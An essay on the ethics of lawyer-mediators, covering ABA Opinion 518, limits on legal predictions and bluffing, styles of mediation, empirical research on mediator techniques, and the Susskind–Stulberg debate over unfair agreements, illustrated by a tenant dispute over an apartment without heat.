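The same article notes that many courts forbid their own staff to predict outcomes for people without lawyers, because they regard this as legal advice. So a clerk may be barred from making a prediction that a mediator in the same courthouse is allowed to make. Guidance for mediators has also varied by state and changed over time, as Waldman shows.

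| Source | What a mediator may say | What she may not say |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina courts, 1999 | Questions about whether a proposal is feasible | Any opinion for or against a proposal |
| Virginia courts' dispute resolution commission, 2000 | General information, such as brochures, statutes and cases | A prediction from applying the law to the parties' facts |
| California court rules | Her view of how the law applies to the facts as presented | What position a party should take as a result |
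| North Carolina's current standards | An opinion, as a last resort, to a party or lawyer who asks for one | Anything that imposes her view of the merits or the terms |
| Virginia's current rules for lawyers | An evaluation, if the parties have given informed consent | An evaluation without that consent |
| Opinion 518 | How a court is likely to rule | That a party should settle because of it |

Waldman concludes that "legal information" has grown to include applying the law to a party's own facts, and she asks what purpose the ban on advice still serves. In practice, it mostly stops the mediator from recommending a decision. That limit can matter, because a party who hears "you will probably lose" still has to decide whether he prefers $10,000 to a small chance of winning. But a frightened or inexperienced party may not notice that he still has a choice.

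Opinion 518 does not override stricter local rules, so lawyer-mediators in Florida are still banned from predicting the court's decision. The mediator in the *Valchine* divorce would have had a better defence under Opinion 518 for his remarks about the embryos, if he honestly believed them and did not use them to tell the wife to settle.

This part of the opinion helps the tenant without heating more than anything in the *Model Standards* does. Her mediator may tell her that courts often reduce the rent on an apartment without heat, and may even say that a judge would probably reduce hers. The mediator may not say, "Don't sign." But the opinion only permits the mediator to speak about the law and doesn't require it, so a mediator who says nothing about the law also complies.

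### Why a mediator may not bluff

Lawyers who negotiate for clients have some licence to mislead. Rule 4.1 forbids them from knowingly making false statements of *material* fact or law, but an official comment says that negotiators do not ordinarily treat certain statements as material facts. These include estimates of what something is worth and statements about what a party would accept as a settlement.

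The ABA applied this rule to mediation in 2006, in Opinion 06-439. Barkett's *Ethics in ADR* lists the opinion's examples. A lawyer whose client would accept $150 may insist that the client will not take less than $200. But an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit will cost $100 per employee when she knows that it will cost $20. The distinction can be narrow. A lawyer whose client's board has authorised a higher figure may say that the client does not wish to settle for more than $50, but not that the board formally rejected anything above $50.

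In its 2006 opinion, the committee held advocates to the same standard of truthfulness in every negotiation, including mediation in which the mediator carries messages between separate rooms. It rejected two other views. Some writers thought lawyers should be more truthful in this kind of mediation, because messages become distorted as they pass from person to person. Others thought lawyers could be less careful, because people who use it accept that they will get imperfect information.

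In footnote 19, the committee then said that Rule 4.1 does not apply to a lawyer-mediator, who represents nobody, but that Rule 8.4(c) may well apply. In its view, however, Rule 8.4(c) "should not impose a more demanding standard of truthfulness" on a lawyer who is mediating than on one representing a client. There is some logic to this, since both lawyers are subject to the same words in Rule 8.4(c), and the committee did not read those words as forbidding an advocate's bluff.

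Opinion 518 reaches the opposite conclusion because a mediator's statements are more likely to mislead a party than the same statements from the other side's lawyer. A party who hears "this is our final offer" from that lawyer expects posturing and discounts it, but a party who has been told that the mediator is neutral will probably take what she says at face value. A mediator who knows that the other side will pay more therefore may not say that "this is the best offer the opposing party will make". She also may not make misleading statements about the strength of a party's case.

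This is the better argument, because whether a statement deceives someone depends on what that person has reason to believe. It also fits Stulberg's point that people confide in a mediator because she is not an opponent. Opinion 518 quotes footnote 19 in a footnote but never expressly withdraws it. Its main text says only that the 2006 opinion did not address the duties of lawyer-mediators. A mediator accused of bluffing before October 2025 could at least cite the old footnote in her defence.

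### Carrying someone else's bluff

A mediator may pass on a party's bluff if she makes clear who said it and does not suggest that she believes it. In the American Arbitration Association article's example, a plaintiff tells the mediator in caucus to demand "$50,000 and no less", then adds that he is flexible. The mediator may not tell the defendant that the plaintiff will not take less. She may repeat the demand as his, but the article warns that passing on only part of a message can also mislead.

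The mediator cannot correct the impression by revealing that the plaintiff is flexible, because he told her this in confidence. Norman Feit, a former head of litigation at Goldman Sachs who now works as a neutral, advises in the American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications* that the mediator first warn the party that he will lose credibility if he takes a hard position and later abandons it. If he insists, she should pass on his exact words without commenting on whether he means them. Feit also favours bringing the parties together, because the mediator cannot distort what they say to each other directly.

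Some familiar techniques now need more care. People often think less of an idea because it came from their opponent (reactive devaluation), so a party who has thought of a good compromise may ask the mediator to present it as the mediator's own. Waldman says that the mediator could surely tell the other side that "an idea emerged" in her discussions. If they ask whose idea it was, she might reply, "does it matter?" But a mediator who claims that she thought of it is telling a small lie. Stulberg's mediator may tell a union that the employer will not accept a demand, but under Opinion 518 a lawyer-mediator may not say this if she knows that the employer would accept it.

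The opinion lets a mediator relay falsehoods that Rule 4.1 does not count as false statements of material fact, such as an exaggerated bottom line, but this permission does not cover every false statement. Suppose the landlord says in caucus that the law requires full rent whether or not the heating works, and asks the mediator to tell the tenant so. This misstates the law. A mediator who knows that and passes the claim on without comment could not rely on the permission, even if she named the landlord as the source. If the landlord never raises the subject, she has no false statement to pass on.

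### The dispute over mediators' proposals

Opinion 518 has also prompted a dispute about mediators' settlement proposals, which it does not mention. When talks stall, a mediator may suggest a figure and ask each side privately whether it would accept. Typically, neither learns the other's answer unless both say yes. *Mediation after ABA Opinion 518* (Kichaven, 2025) argues that the opinion restricts how mediators can use these proposals. According to Feit's article, the reasoning is that a mediator who chooses any figure other than the exact midpoint has moved towards one side and is no longer neutral.

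Feit replies that the midpoint is not especially neutral. If a seller opens at $1 million and the buyer at $100,000, the midpoint is $550,000. If the seller had opened at $2 million, it would have been $1,050,000 for the same property. The mediator's figure is only her estimate of what both sides might accept, each for its own reasons. Mark Helm, in *In defense of mediators' proposals*, likewise denies that a proposal implies legal advice or a judgment about anyone's best interest, and says that legal decisions stay with each side's own lawyer.

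Helm's defence works well for parties who have lawyers. A tenant or a former employee without one may hear "I propose $10,000" as "$10,000 is a fair price". Feit recommends making the proposal in writing and stating that the figure reflects where the case might settle, not what the mediator thinks it is worth. He also suggests urging the parties to evaluate the proposal with their counsel, which again assumes they have counsel.

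### When one lawyer represented both sides

Former Model Rule 2.2 allowed a lawyer to act as an "intermediary" between clients, representing all of them while helping to arrange a partnership, a joint venture or, in some cases, a divorce. Unlike a mediator, the intermediary owed a lawyer's duties to each client.

The rule required the lawyer to explain the risks of sharing a lawyer, including the effect on privilege, and to get each client's consent. She had to reasonably believe that she could be impartial, that the clients could reach terms compatible with their best interests, that each could make adequately informed decisions, and that failure would do little harm to any of them. If any client asked her to withdraw, she had to stop representing all the clients in that matter.

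The ABA deleted Rule 2.2 in 2002 as part of its Ethics 2000 revision. The revision commission thought lawyers had not understood how an intermediary differed from a mediator, or how Rule 2.2 related to Rule 1.7, the general rule on conflicts between clients. A lawyer who disliked the strict conditions of Rule 2.2 could treat the work as ordinary joint representation under Rule 1.7.

A lawyer who represents several people in one matter must now satisfy Rule 1.7, including its requirement of written consent, while a lawyer who represents none of them comes under Rule 2.4. Under Rule 2.2, since deleted, an intermediary had to consider whether an agreement could serve everyone's best interests. Opinion 518 says this is not a mediator's role. Joint representation is still allowed, but Rule 2.2 was the only rule written for a lawyer who was supposed to be impartial and also protect the parties.

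### A divorce agreement for two people without lawyers

Suppose a couple with no lawyers agree in mediation that the wife will keep the house and the husband will keep his pension. They ask the mediator, who is a lawyer, to write up the agreement because they cannot afford two more lawyers and the mediator already knows what they want.

The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1178* (2019) says that a lawyer-mediator comes under Rule 2.4, not the rules for representing clients. She may generally run the mediation as she thinks best, so long as she fully discloses that she is a disinterested mediator who does not represent anyone, and explains the consequences. She may also put the couple's agreement in writing.

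Writing down what two people have said is simple unless they have left something out. This couple may not have discussed who pays the mortgage before the house is put in the wife's name, or what happens if she sells it the following year. A lawyer for either spouse would fill these gaps in that client's favour, but the mediator has no client, and almost any clause she chooses will favour one spouse. To remain neutral, she has to take each gap back to the couple and let them decide, and they may well ask her what people usually do.

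A lawyer-mediator who also represents both spouses in their divorce is no longer only a neutral. Menkel-Meadow and Plapinger noted in 2002 that lawyers still disagreed about whether mediation was the practice of law, but representing people in court plainly is. She would need to satisfy Rule 1.7, which bars a lawyer from representing clients who assert claims against each other in the same litigation.

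The mediator may also realise that the wife does not know she has a legal claim to part of the pension. What the mediator may tell her depends on where the mediator works. Under Virginia's guidance from 2000, the mediator could have given the wife a copy of the statute, but could not have predicted what she would receive under it. In California, the mediator may explain how the law applies to this pension, but may not advise the wife to ask for a share. Under Opinion 518, the mediator may say that a court would probably award the wife part of it. If the wife then asks whether she should still sign, the mediator should repeat that she is not the wife's lawyer and suggest that the wife find one. According to Waldman, the opinion does not address what a mediator should do when the party cannot afford a lawyer.

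The husband may object that the mediator has cost him half his pension. Achar warns in *The Mediator's Tightrope* that even well-meant efforts to protect a vulnerable party can confuse the mediator's role if she presents them as advocacy. The American Arbitration Association article recommends asking both sides for informed consent before offering any evaluation. If the couple agree at the start that the mediator will tell them both how the law treats their property, the husband has less reason to see her later remarks about his pension as taking his wife's side. If he refuses to agree, his wife will have to learn about her claim from someone else.

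## How far may a mediator inform, evaluate or press the parties?

A lawyer-mediator might tell the tenant without heating that a judge would probably reduce her rent, or might say nothing. The choice depends largely on how the mediator understands the job, which mediators have argued about for thirty years. Ordering the possible interventions from lightest to heaviest makes the argument easier to follow.

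The mildest way for a mediator to influence the parties is to ask a question, such as what the tenant thinks would happen in court, and leave the answer to her. Giving general information goes a little further, for example telling both sides that the state's courts sometimes reduce the rent on an apartment without heat. A mediator who makes a prediction applies the law to the parties' own case and says that a judge would probably take a third off the rent. A mediator who makes a proposal names terms, such as payment of half the arrears now and a working boiler by the first of the month, and asks whether both sides could accept them. The strongest form of influence is urging a party to accept, and the mediator may do this by dwelling on the cost of a trial, calling the party unrealistic or threatening to end the session.

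In practice, informing, evaluating and pressing overlap. "Have you asked anyone whether you owe the full rent?" is a question, but a tenant who hears it from a lawyer will suspect that she owes less.

### Riskin's grid

The best-known classification of these differences comes from Leonard Riskin, an American law professor. In *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (1996), he complained that the field had no widely shared way of describing what mediators do, and offered a grid that he hoped would help people choose a mediator.

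One side of the grid concerns the mediator's role. A facilitative mediator assumes that the parties understand their situation better than she does and mainly need help in talking to each other. An evaluative mediator assumes that they want guidance on a reasonable settlement and that her training or experience qualifies her to give it. The other side concerns how widely she defines the problem. In the tenant's case the grid would look like this:

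| | Narrow problem: how much rent is due | Broad problem: what each side needs from the tenancy |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitative | Asks each side how strong its case is and what a trial would cost | Asks what would make the tenancy work for the next few years |
| Evaluative | Predicts what a judge would order and suggests a figure | Suggests a package of repairs, reduced arrears and a longer lease |

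Mediators soon used the grid to judge each other. *Has the Evaluative Label Outlived Its Usefulness* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2013) reports that "evaluative" is rarely a compliment among mediators, and that a colleague of the author had wondered whether it was all right to accept a client's request for evaluative mediation.

Riskin (2003), in *Decisionmaking in Mediation*, replaced his terms "facilitative" and "evaluative" with "elicitive" and "directive", which describe whether the mediator draws decisions out of the parties or steers them. He had come to think the old terms were part of the problem, because a mediator can evaluate a case in a way that helps the parties think for themselves, and can push them hard without evaluating anything. He also proposed a more elaborate set of grids that show how much influence the mediator, the parties and their lawyers each have over particular decisions,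 including how to run the session.

The revision is more accurate but harder to remember. *True enough*, a later defence of the original, argues that students new to mediation need a simple model. John Lande, another law professor, would rather drop the traditional models and look at each mediator's routines, meaning what she does by default and how she handles difficult moments. Riskin's 2003 terms are more useful for the tenant's case, because a prediction that the tenant asks for and then weighs for herself is evaluative without being very directive.

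### Is a mediator who evaluates still mediating?

In *Mapping Mediation*, Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love (1998), who both taught mediation in law schools, thought Riskin was wrong to include evaluation in his map of mediation. They accepted that many mediators assess the fair or likely court outcome, and that processes mixing assessment with facilitation can be useful. But they objected to calling the assessment mediation, especially while states were deciding how to regulate the profession.

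Critics of evaluative mediation say that parties who expect an opinion on the merits have a reason to argue to the mediator as they would to a judge, and to hide the weaknesses she needs to know about. The party who comes off worse may stop trusting her. Her opinion may also be wrong, since she formed it in a few hours from what each side chose to show her, and nobody can appeal against it. They add that if evaluating legal claims is part of the job, mediators need legal training, and many of the volunteers who settle neighbourhood disputes would have to stop.

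Those who defend evaluation reply that many clients want it. *Reports of ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Forces* (Herman, 2018) describes an American Bar Association study of mediation quality, conducted between 2006 and 2008 using focus groups, questionnaires and telephone interviews. Most users thought a mediator's analysis of the case was helpful, though they disagreed about which analytical techniques were appropriate and when. Alexander, in *Mediation Meta Model*, cites a 2013 International Mediation Institute survey in which users said they did not want mediators who stick to one style. But the American study covered civil cases in which the parties had lawyers and so could check the mediator's opinion against another one, which the tenant can't do.

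Another reply to Kovach and Love is that evaluation can't be separated from ordinary questioning in the way they want. A mediator who asks a party how he would prove his claim has usually noticed that the party will struggle to prove it, so a ban on evaluation would have to cover many ordinary questions. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that evaluation and mediation are incompatible. It doesn't answer the objection that the label "mediation" can mislead. People who agree to mediation expecting help with a conversation have not agreed to hear a stranger's assessment of their case, and they can ask for one beforehand if they want it.

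### Mediators who do not aim at a settlement

Baruch Bush and the communication scholar Joseph Folger went further than Kovach and Love in limiting the mediator's influence. In the 1990s they developed transformative mediation, which treats conflict as a breakdown in how people deal with each other. People in a dispute tend to feel weak and confused and to become absorbed in their own position. The mediator supports "empowerment", in which a party regains the confidence and clarity to make decisions, and "recognition", in which a party becomes able to see the other's point of view. A settlement may follow, but the mediator does not try to produce one.

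This rules out most of the interventions above, including the proposal and the push to accept. It would also have ruled out some of what Burns did in the rent dispute between Julie and Maureen, such as sketching a possible settlement. But a transformative mediator would see Julie's question to Maureen about whether she knew how hard it was to be poor as the most valuable part of the session, whatever happened to the flooring money.

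Robert Condlin, a law professor, attacked the approach in a 2013 article, accusing it in the title of "intransigence, exclusivity, and hype". Bush and Folger answered that he had read the literature selectively, misrepresented their theory and made spurious arguments about the research, but they declined to rebut him point by point. The exchange left a practical problem unresolved. Courts send many people to mediation to deal with a claim for money, and these people may reasonably expect a mediator who cares whether they settle it.

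The transformative approach could still help the tenant. Empowerment includes understanding one's options, so the mediator might ask her whether she wanted to find anything out before deciding. If she said no, the mediator would probably not pursue it.

### Three ways of treating the law

Riskin's grid is mainly about the mediator's influence over the parties. *Identifying the Role of Social Norms in Mediation* (Waldman, 1997) examines where the standards for a good agreement come from. Mediation had spread from labour and neighbourhood disputes to environmental, personal injury, securities and bioethics disputes, and Waldman argued that mediators had begun to treat social norms, including legal rules, in three different ways.

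In norm-generating mediation, the parties create the standards that guide their agreement, and the mediator does not bring in outside ones. For example, two neighbours who share a driveway might decide that whoever leaves for work first gets the space nearest the road. No statute covers this, so it would not help them if the mediator looked for one.

A norm-educating mediator tells the parties which norms are relevant to their dispute but does not encourage them to adopt any. For example, a divorcing couple may have agreed on child support without knowing that their state has a formula for it. The mediator explains the formula and its purpose. If they still prefer their own figure, she helps them write it down, though a judge may have to approve it.

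A norm-advocating mediator explains the relevant norms and also argues for including them in the agreement. Suppose a hospital patient has left written instructions refusing a ventilator, but her children want the doctors to use one. The mediator can help the family and the doctors discuss timing, pain relief and who will be present, but will not treat the patient's refusal as negotiable, because the patient has the most at stake and isn't taking part in the mediation.

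The Kluwer Mediation Blog post prefers Waldman's scheme to the word "evaluative", because mediators who ignore legal and social norms strengthen the case of critics such as the English researcher Hazel Genn, who said that mediation "is not about just settlement, it is just about settlement". The scheme is also more precise. A mediator who pushes two people towards the midpoint between their offers is highly directive but may ignore norms, while a norm-educating mediator can be barely directive.

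It also clarifies Stulberg's example of the tenant with the white walls, whose mediator announced that everyone knew the rules and the tenant must pay. That mediator was norm-advocating, which benefited the landlord. In the case of the apartment without heating, a norm-advocating mediator would insist on a rent reduction, which would benefit the tenant. A norm-educating mediator would tell both sides about the reduction and let the tenant pay in full if she still wanted to. A norm-generating mediator would let her sign without mentioning the reduction.

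### What happens when mediators evaluate or press

Mediators have often claimed that their own style is the one that works. According to Wissler and Weiner (2017), in *How Do Mediator Actions Affect Mediation Outcomes*, such claims often rested on assumptions, anecdotes and untested beliefs. The American Bar Association's dispute resolution section set up a task force in 2013 to check these claims. Its members found 91 articles and kept 47 studies that linked a mediator's actions to an outcome. Wissler (2017) sets out the findings in *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques*. Thirteen of the studies dealt with general civil cases, eight with family cases and seven with collective bargaining, and five were simulations. All the sessions took place in person.

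No technique had the same effect everywhere, and for most combinations of technique and result, at least as many studies found no effect as found one. The general pattern was as follows:

| What the mediator does | Effect on settlement | Effect on the parties' views and relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the parties for their own solutions | Generally more settlements | Better or unchanged |
| Gives more attention to emotions and relationships | Generally more, or no change | Better or unchanged |
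| Evaluates the case, or suggests or recommends terms | Generally more, or no change | Better in some studies, worse or unchanged in others |
| Presses or directs | Generally more, or no change, but fewer in some studies | Worse or unchanged in almost every study |
| Uses caucuses during the session | More in labour disputes, no change elsewhere | Generally worse or unchanged |

Lawyers now argue about mediators' proposals. Civil cases were more likely to settle when the mediator recommended particular terms, and employment cases were more likely to settle when the mediator made a formal proposal. In divorce mediation, a recommendation made no difference to whether the parties settled.

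Nineteen of the studies measured how pressure or direction from the mediator related to settlement. Several found different effects for different tactics or groups, so the following counts overlap. Eleven found more settlements on at least one comparison, 14 found no effect on at least one, and five found fewer settlements or some other bad result. Eight studies looked at the parties' own views. Six of those found some harm, and only one found a benefit, in a simulated quarrel between roommates whose mediators had about four hours' training.

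Two overlapping studies of civil cases by James Wall and colleagues compared mediators who pressed the parties, mediators who gave a balanced analysis of both sides' strengths and weaknesses, and mediators who stayed out of the merits. Those who gave the analysis settled the most cases, followed by those who pressed. Parties were less satisfied with these two groups, taken together, than with the mediators who stayed out of the merits. Mediators who pressed settled the most cases when they had told the parties at the start that they would. Parties who expect a push may mind it less, or may have chosen that mediator because they wanted one.

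In one study of lower-value civil cases, parties tended to see the process and the mediator as less fair when the mediator was strongly evaluative, though they were no less satisfied. The effect on perceived fairness was statistically significant for plaintiffs but not for defendants. The study classified mediators as evaluative partly by whether they wanted the parties to accept a particular settlement, so its measure combines giving an opinion with applying pressure.

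Researchers struggle to show that pressure causes any of this. In a study of community mediation, pressure was associated with fewer settlements and with parties achieving less of what they wanted, but the researchers suspected that stubborn parties both provoked the pressure and refused to settle. In a study of various kinds of dispute, pressure was associated with worse results when hostility between the parties was low and better results when it was high. An experiment that randomly assigned techniques would show whether pressure causes these results, but few mediators could follow a script through a real dispute. The task force also gave every study equal weight, however rigorous it was.

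One of the more careful studies in the review, a 2016 report by Maryland's Administrative Office of the Courts, looked at child access cases, in which separated parents argue over time with their children. It controlled for factors including the complexity of the case, hostility and the parents' attitudes beforehand. Mediators who were more "directing" gave opinions, told people how to behave, or praised or criticised one parent. They were no more likely to get an agreement or a consent order, and their cases led to more adversarial motions in court afterwards. For the result on motions, directing also included asking questions that steered parents towards a solution. Parents gave directing mediators lower marks on a combined measure of respect, listening without judging, not taking sides and not controlling the decisions. Directing was not linked to differences in parents' other opinions,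 including their satisfaction with the process and how they got on six months later.

Wissler also reports that parties who spent more time in caucus were more likely to return to court with an enforcement action, while parties whose mediators drew solutions out of them were less likely to. This fits the idea that people keep to terms they worked out together, although people who can't sit in the same room may be more likely to break an agreement anyway.

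Since the review, its principal author, Roselle Wissler, has published studies with Art Hinshaw on what mediators do before the first session and whether they open it jointly or in caucus, according to a list at Arizona State University. These studies concern the early stages of mediation more than the effects of evaluating or pressing the parties.

None of this research addresses the tenant's problem. If she signs away a defence she has never heard of and is happy with the mediator, the session counts as a settlement with a satisfied party.

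### When impartiality and free choice come apart

Maryland's combined measure merges two complaints, that the mediator took sides and that she controlled the decisions, but a mediator can do either without the other.

If the mediator keeps the landlord and the tenant until midnight, tells each that going to court would be foolish, and warns that she will walk out if either refuses her figure, she favours neither party but damages the self-determination of both. Of the interventions, urging a party to accept is the most dangerous to free choice. Making a proposal comes next, because a party may take a suggested figure for the right answer. Asking a question or giving general information usually leaves the decision with the party, or gives the party a better basis for it.

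Giving information is harder to reconcile with impartiality. If the mediator tells the tenant about the rent reduction, the tenant can choose more freely, but the landlord may lose several hundred dollars and is likely to accuse the mediator of taking sides. A fair test is whether she would have done the same with the positions reversed, for example by telling a landlord about a right to late fees that he was about to give up unknowingly. If so, she has shown no favouritism, even though the information helps only one party. She will still have trouble convincing the first landlord of this unless both parties agreed at the start to hear the law from her.

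Treating both sides alike does not always protect impartiality either. A mediator might tell a landlord and a tenant, in the same words, that a trial could cost $5,000. The landlord may decide to risk it, but the tenant, who is afraid of losing her home, will probably agree to almost anything.

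## Should a mediator stop an unfair agreement?

The parties make the decision, however much a mediator informs or presses them, and sometimes they agree to something unfair. Suppose the tenant without heating owes $6,000 on paper and is about to agree to pay all of it. She still doesn't know that a judge who heard about the broken boiler would probably cut the debt to about $2,500. The mediator can let the agreement go through, refuse to take part in it, or try to change it.

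The best-known argument over this choice began when Susskind's *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (1981) called for accountable mediators. Stulberg listed the mediator's functions in his reply to it. John McCrory, a law professor whose experience was in labour mediation, also replied in the same volume of the *Vermont Law Review*.

### Three deals that pleased everyone at the table

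Susskind, a planner at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the usual picture of a mediator came from labour disputes and did not fit environmental ones. In a labour dispute, the union and the employer are known from the start, and the law settles who speaks for the workers. Both sides fear a strike, and they can correct a bad deal when they bargain again within a few years. A dispute over a dam may involve many groups with no settled spokesmen, some of which would be happy with no agreement, and the parties cannot renegotiate a dam once it is built.

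A flood in 1959 washed away topsoil and destroyed many homes and businesses in the Snoqualmie valley, east of Seattle. The Army Corps of Engineers planned a dam, environmentalists resisted it for years, and the governor vetoed it twice. In 1974 he invited two mediators. They searched public records and asked around for people with influence among the farmers, townspeople and environmentalists, then chose ten negotiators. By December the ten had agreed that the dam should go on a different fork of the river, and the farmers and townspeople had accepted limits on building in the valley.

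At Brayton Point in Massachusetts, the federal government wanted a large power station to burn coal instead of oil. The company said this would cost far more than the government estimated and prepared to go to court. David O'Connor mediated between the company and the state and federal agencies for eleven months. The parties agreed that three of the plant's four units would switch to coal and that the state would set emission limits to last at least ten years.

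The Foothills case concerned a dam and water treatment plant near Denver. The city's Water Board had turned down professional mediators but accepted a congressman, Tim Wirth, who had already written in support of the project. Wirth settled the main terms with the Water Board, the Corps of Engineers and the Environmental Protection Agency. Their last session began at ten at night, and he insisted that it continue until they agreed. He brought in the environmental groups only after that, and they obtained a few small changes. The Water Board got its dam in return for promising minimum flows in the river, a conservation programme and a citizens' advisory committee, and paying the environmentalists' legal fees.

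The negotiators were satisfied in all three cases, but Susskind objected on behalf of people outside the negotiations. The Snoqualmie plan would push building into other parts of the Seattle region. Coal smoke from Brayton Point might worsen acid rain across the Northeast, and nobody had seriously considered leaving the plant on oil. Denver's water customers, who might face shortages later, had not chosen anyone to represent them.

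He therefore wanted environmental mediators to concern themselves with four things: the effect of an agreement on groups with little or no representation, including future generations; joint gains the parties had missed, meaning changes that would leave some better off and none worse off; long-term effects and spillovers; and the precedent the agreement would set.

None of the four directly concerns a weak party who takes part in the mediation, like the tenant. Susskind addressed that separately, saying that agreements should be "just and stable". He described a powerful party that holds out for what it wants until the weaker ones accept a small gain because they would otherwise get nothing. Everybody signs, but other weak groups learn that such pressure works and may refuse to negotiate next time. A mediator might need to strengthen the weaker side's ability to bargain. She should probably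 refuse a case in which power was too unequal, and probably withdraw if a party wanted an agreement that was unjust to another participant or to someone absent.

He also wanted mediators to answer for the results, by which he meant that the people affected could chastise, fire or sue them. He rejected licensing, partly because it would hamper people like Wirth. He preferred to attach mediators to courts or public agencies, under legislation that spelled out their duties, and to give poorer groups public money to take part.

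### Would people still confide in such a mediator?

Stulberg had argued that people confide only in a neutral, and he applied this to Wirth. A group would hesitate to tell a congressman that its members disagreed, or which fallback terms it would accept. The parties might trade concessions on the dam for his help with something else. An agreement that depended on his power would last only as long as his career. Stulberg also asked whether a mediator "with clout" could threaten a stubborn party with political revenge, or schedule meetings when a difficult party could not attend. Susskind had listed what such a mediator should achieve but had not said what he must not do.

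Wirth did get an agreement, and it was still holding a year later. Stulberg accepted that people with power over the parties can settle disputes, as police officers and school principals do every day, but he denied that this was mediation.

The trust argument is weaker against a mediator who has no favoured project and only refuses to help with unfair terms. Suppose the landlord says in caucus, "I know I'd only get $2,500 in court, but she hasn't worked that out." He would not say this to a mediator who might act on it. A strictly neutral mediator might hear it, but she would have to keep it to herself, so the tenant would be no better off. When a union and an employer confide their priorities, the mediator can find a trade that helps both. The trust argument is much less persuasive in the landlord's case, because his advantage depends on the tenant's ignorance.

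### Who asked the mediator to find the best result?

Stulberg criticized the concern for joint gains most strongly of the four. To know that the parties had missed no joint gains, a mediator would have to consider every technical solution and find out what everyone affected by the problem wanted. She would also have to forecast jobs, taxes, population and school places under each solution, and compare all the solutions with doing nothing. He doubted that an environmental dispute had a best solution even in principle.

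His deeper objection was that even if the mediator could identify the right result, she would not be entitled to hold out for it. A wage settlement might limit public transport and so increase pollution from cars, but this does not entitle a labour mediator to insist on a different wage. He thought Susskind had confused whether an outcome is desirable with whether someone in a particular job may act to bring it about, and warned of "philosopher-kings".

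This objection partly applies to Susskind's article. In his conclusion he says only that mediators "ought to be concerned" about the four matters, but earlier he says they should accept responsibility for "ensuring" that agreements are as fair and stable as possible. A concerned mediator can ask questions, suggest another option or leave, but ensuring a result requires the power to prevent other results. Susskind did address who would authorise the mediator, since he wanted legislatures to define her duties. Stulberg considered the idea that the parties might agree to such a role but did not discuss legislation.

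Joint gains are also a poor guide to fairness. If the landlord and the tenant are arguing only about money, any change that saves her a dollar costs him a dollar. Every figure between $2,500 and $6,000 therefore meets the joint-gains standard, and a mediator could satisfy it while letting the tenant pay everything. Both parties can gain only if they add something to the deal, for example if he mends the boiler before winter and she signs a longer lease. A mediator needs no special authority to suggest such additions. Stulberg's own mediator did much the same when he steered a union from extra vacation towards a day off after Thanksgiving.

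### People who are not in the room

In Stulberg's account, a mediator presses the parties to think about outsiders who could block their agreement, because a blocked agreement is no use to the parties. Susskind wanted the mediator to also protect outsiders who cannot block it. Stulberg replied that a mediator "cannot deal with absent parties", since she does not know who they are, what they would have said or what matters most to them.

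This argument is convincing for Denver. Some residents wanted unlimited water and others wanted less traffic and cleaner air, so a mediator who spoke for "the public" would have been choosing between them. But an absent person's wishes are sometimes obvious. Mediators also cannot avoid the question of who is represented, because somebody has to decide who takes part in the negotiations. The Snoqualmie mediators picked the ten negotiators themselves. Wirth assumed that one prominent environmentalist could speak for the whole coalition, but learned that the environmentalist could not, and splinter groups later challenged the agreement.

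Stulberg also argued that if mediation cannot protect the public, people should use a procedure that can. He compared making the mediator protect the public to letting her impose a decision when the parties deadlock, which would turn mediation into arbitration.

Brayton Point suggests that people do not always have to choose between mediation and a formal process. While O'Connor was mediating, the federal agencies carried on with the formal process, including an environmental study of the mediated plan, and the public could speak at hearings. Susskind thought closed talks were more acceptable when the result had to face public scrutiny afterwards, but the tenant's agreement will not face any. Her alternative is court, where she might save $3,500 if she brings up the boiler. She needs to know that to choose sensibly between court and mediation, so telling her that mediation is the wrong procedure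 helps only if somebody also tells her why.

### "I told you at the start"

A mediator might try to meet the objections by announcing in advance that she will help only with agreements that meet her standards, and that otherwise she will leave and may criticise the parties in public. If they still want her, they have accepted the consequences. Stulberg agreed that there was nothing wrong with this, but he asked exactly what they had accepted, since the mediator might do her own research, raise subjects they did not want to discuss, invite other people or report the talks to colleagues. He thought this was more like hiring an expert to solve a problem, and that calling both services mediation would seriously mislead people.

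At this point the disagreement is mostly about a label, although labels matter to people choosing a service. Stulberg did not consider how an announcement would also affect the tenant. If the mediator says at the outset that she will not help with a settlement far above what a judge would order, the tenant learns that a judge might order less, and she may ask about it. The landlord may refuse to mediate on those terms. If he sues instead, the tenant will go to court knowing that a judge might order less, but probably without a lawyer.

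When a mediator announces her role, only the parties can accept it. The Seattle residents who would live with the Snoqualmie plan were not among the ten people in the room, so they could not agree to a mediator who ignored them, however clearly she explained her role.

### The discriminatory hiring agreement

Stulberg accepted that nobody can be neutral about everything. He imagined an employer and a union who agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy. The mediator should press them to consider whether it is legal, whether they would want everyone to act on the same principle, whether their members and the authorities will accept it, and whether it is in their interests. If they still want the policy, she may withdraw, but in his view she then acts on her conscience as a moral agent and not as a mediator. He compared her to a soldier ordered to do something morally heinous.

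The comparison with a soldier works against Stulberg, because military law does not leave refusal entirely to the soldier's conscience. It distinguishes lawful orders from unlawful ones and expects soldiers to refuse the most flagrantly unlawful. If every decent mediator would walk away from a discriminatory agreement, the profession could put that in its code, and the parties would know in advance. Stulberg's main complaint about Susskind's mediator was that no principles of office governed the role, so nobody could predict what the mediator would do. A mediator who withdraws whenever her private conscience requires it is at least as hard to predict.

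His questions also let a mediator raise the interests of people who are absent. The job applicants whom the policy would exclude may have no power to block it, but a mediator who asks whether everyone should be free to discriminate is asking on their behalf, even if she does not know who they are.

But the example does not settle the tenant's case, because the hiring policy is illegal and hurts outsiders. A mediator may reasonably be slower to stop the tenant from making a lawful agreement that hurts only herself.

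### What if the parties could sue?

McCrory, in *Environmental Mediation*, worried chiefly about lawsuits. He pointed out that a mediator who could be sued over an agreement's terms would have a personal stake in the outcome, perhaps a larger one than any of the parties. She would also have to defend herself, so a court would probably examine everything the parties had told her in private. Parties would stop confiding in mediators, mediators would have to buy malpractice insurance, and able people would refuse to do the work. He noted that, on Susskind's account of acid rain, O'Connor might have faced claims for damage that would take years to appear.

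If people could sue a mediator over bad agreements but not over failed talks, she would also have a stake in the talks failing. A mediator who takes a percentage of the settlement has the opposite problem, because she gains only if the parties settle.

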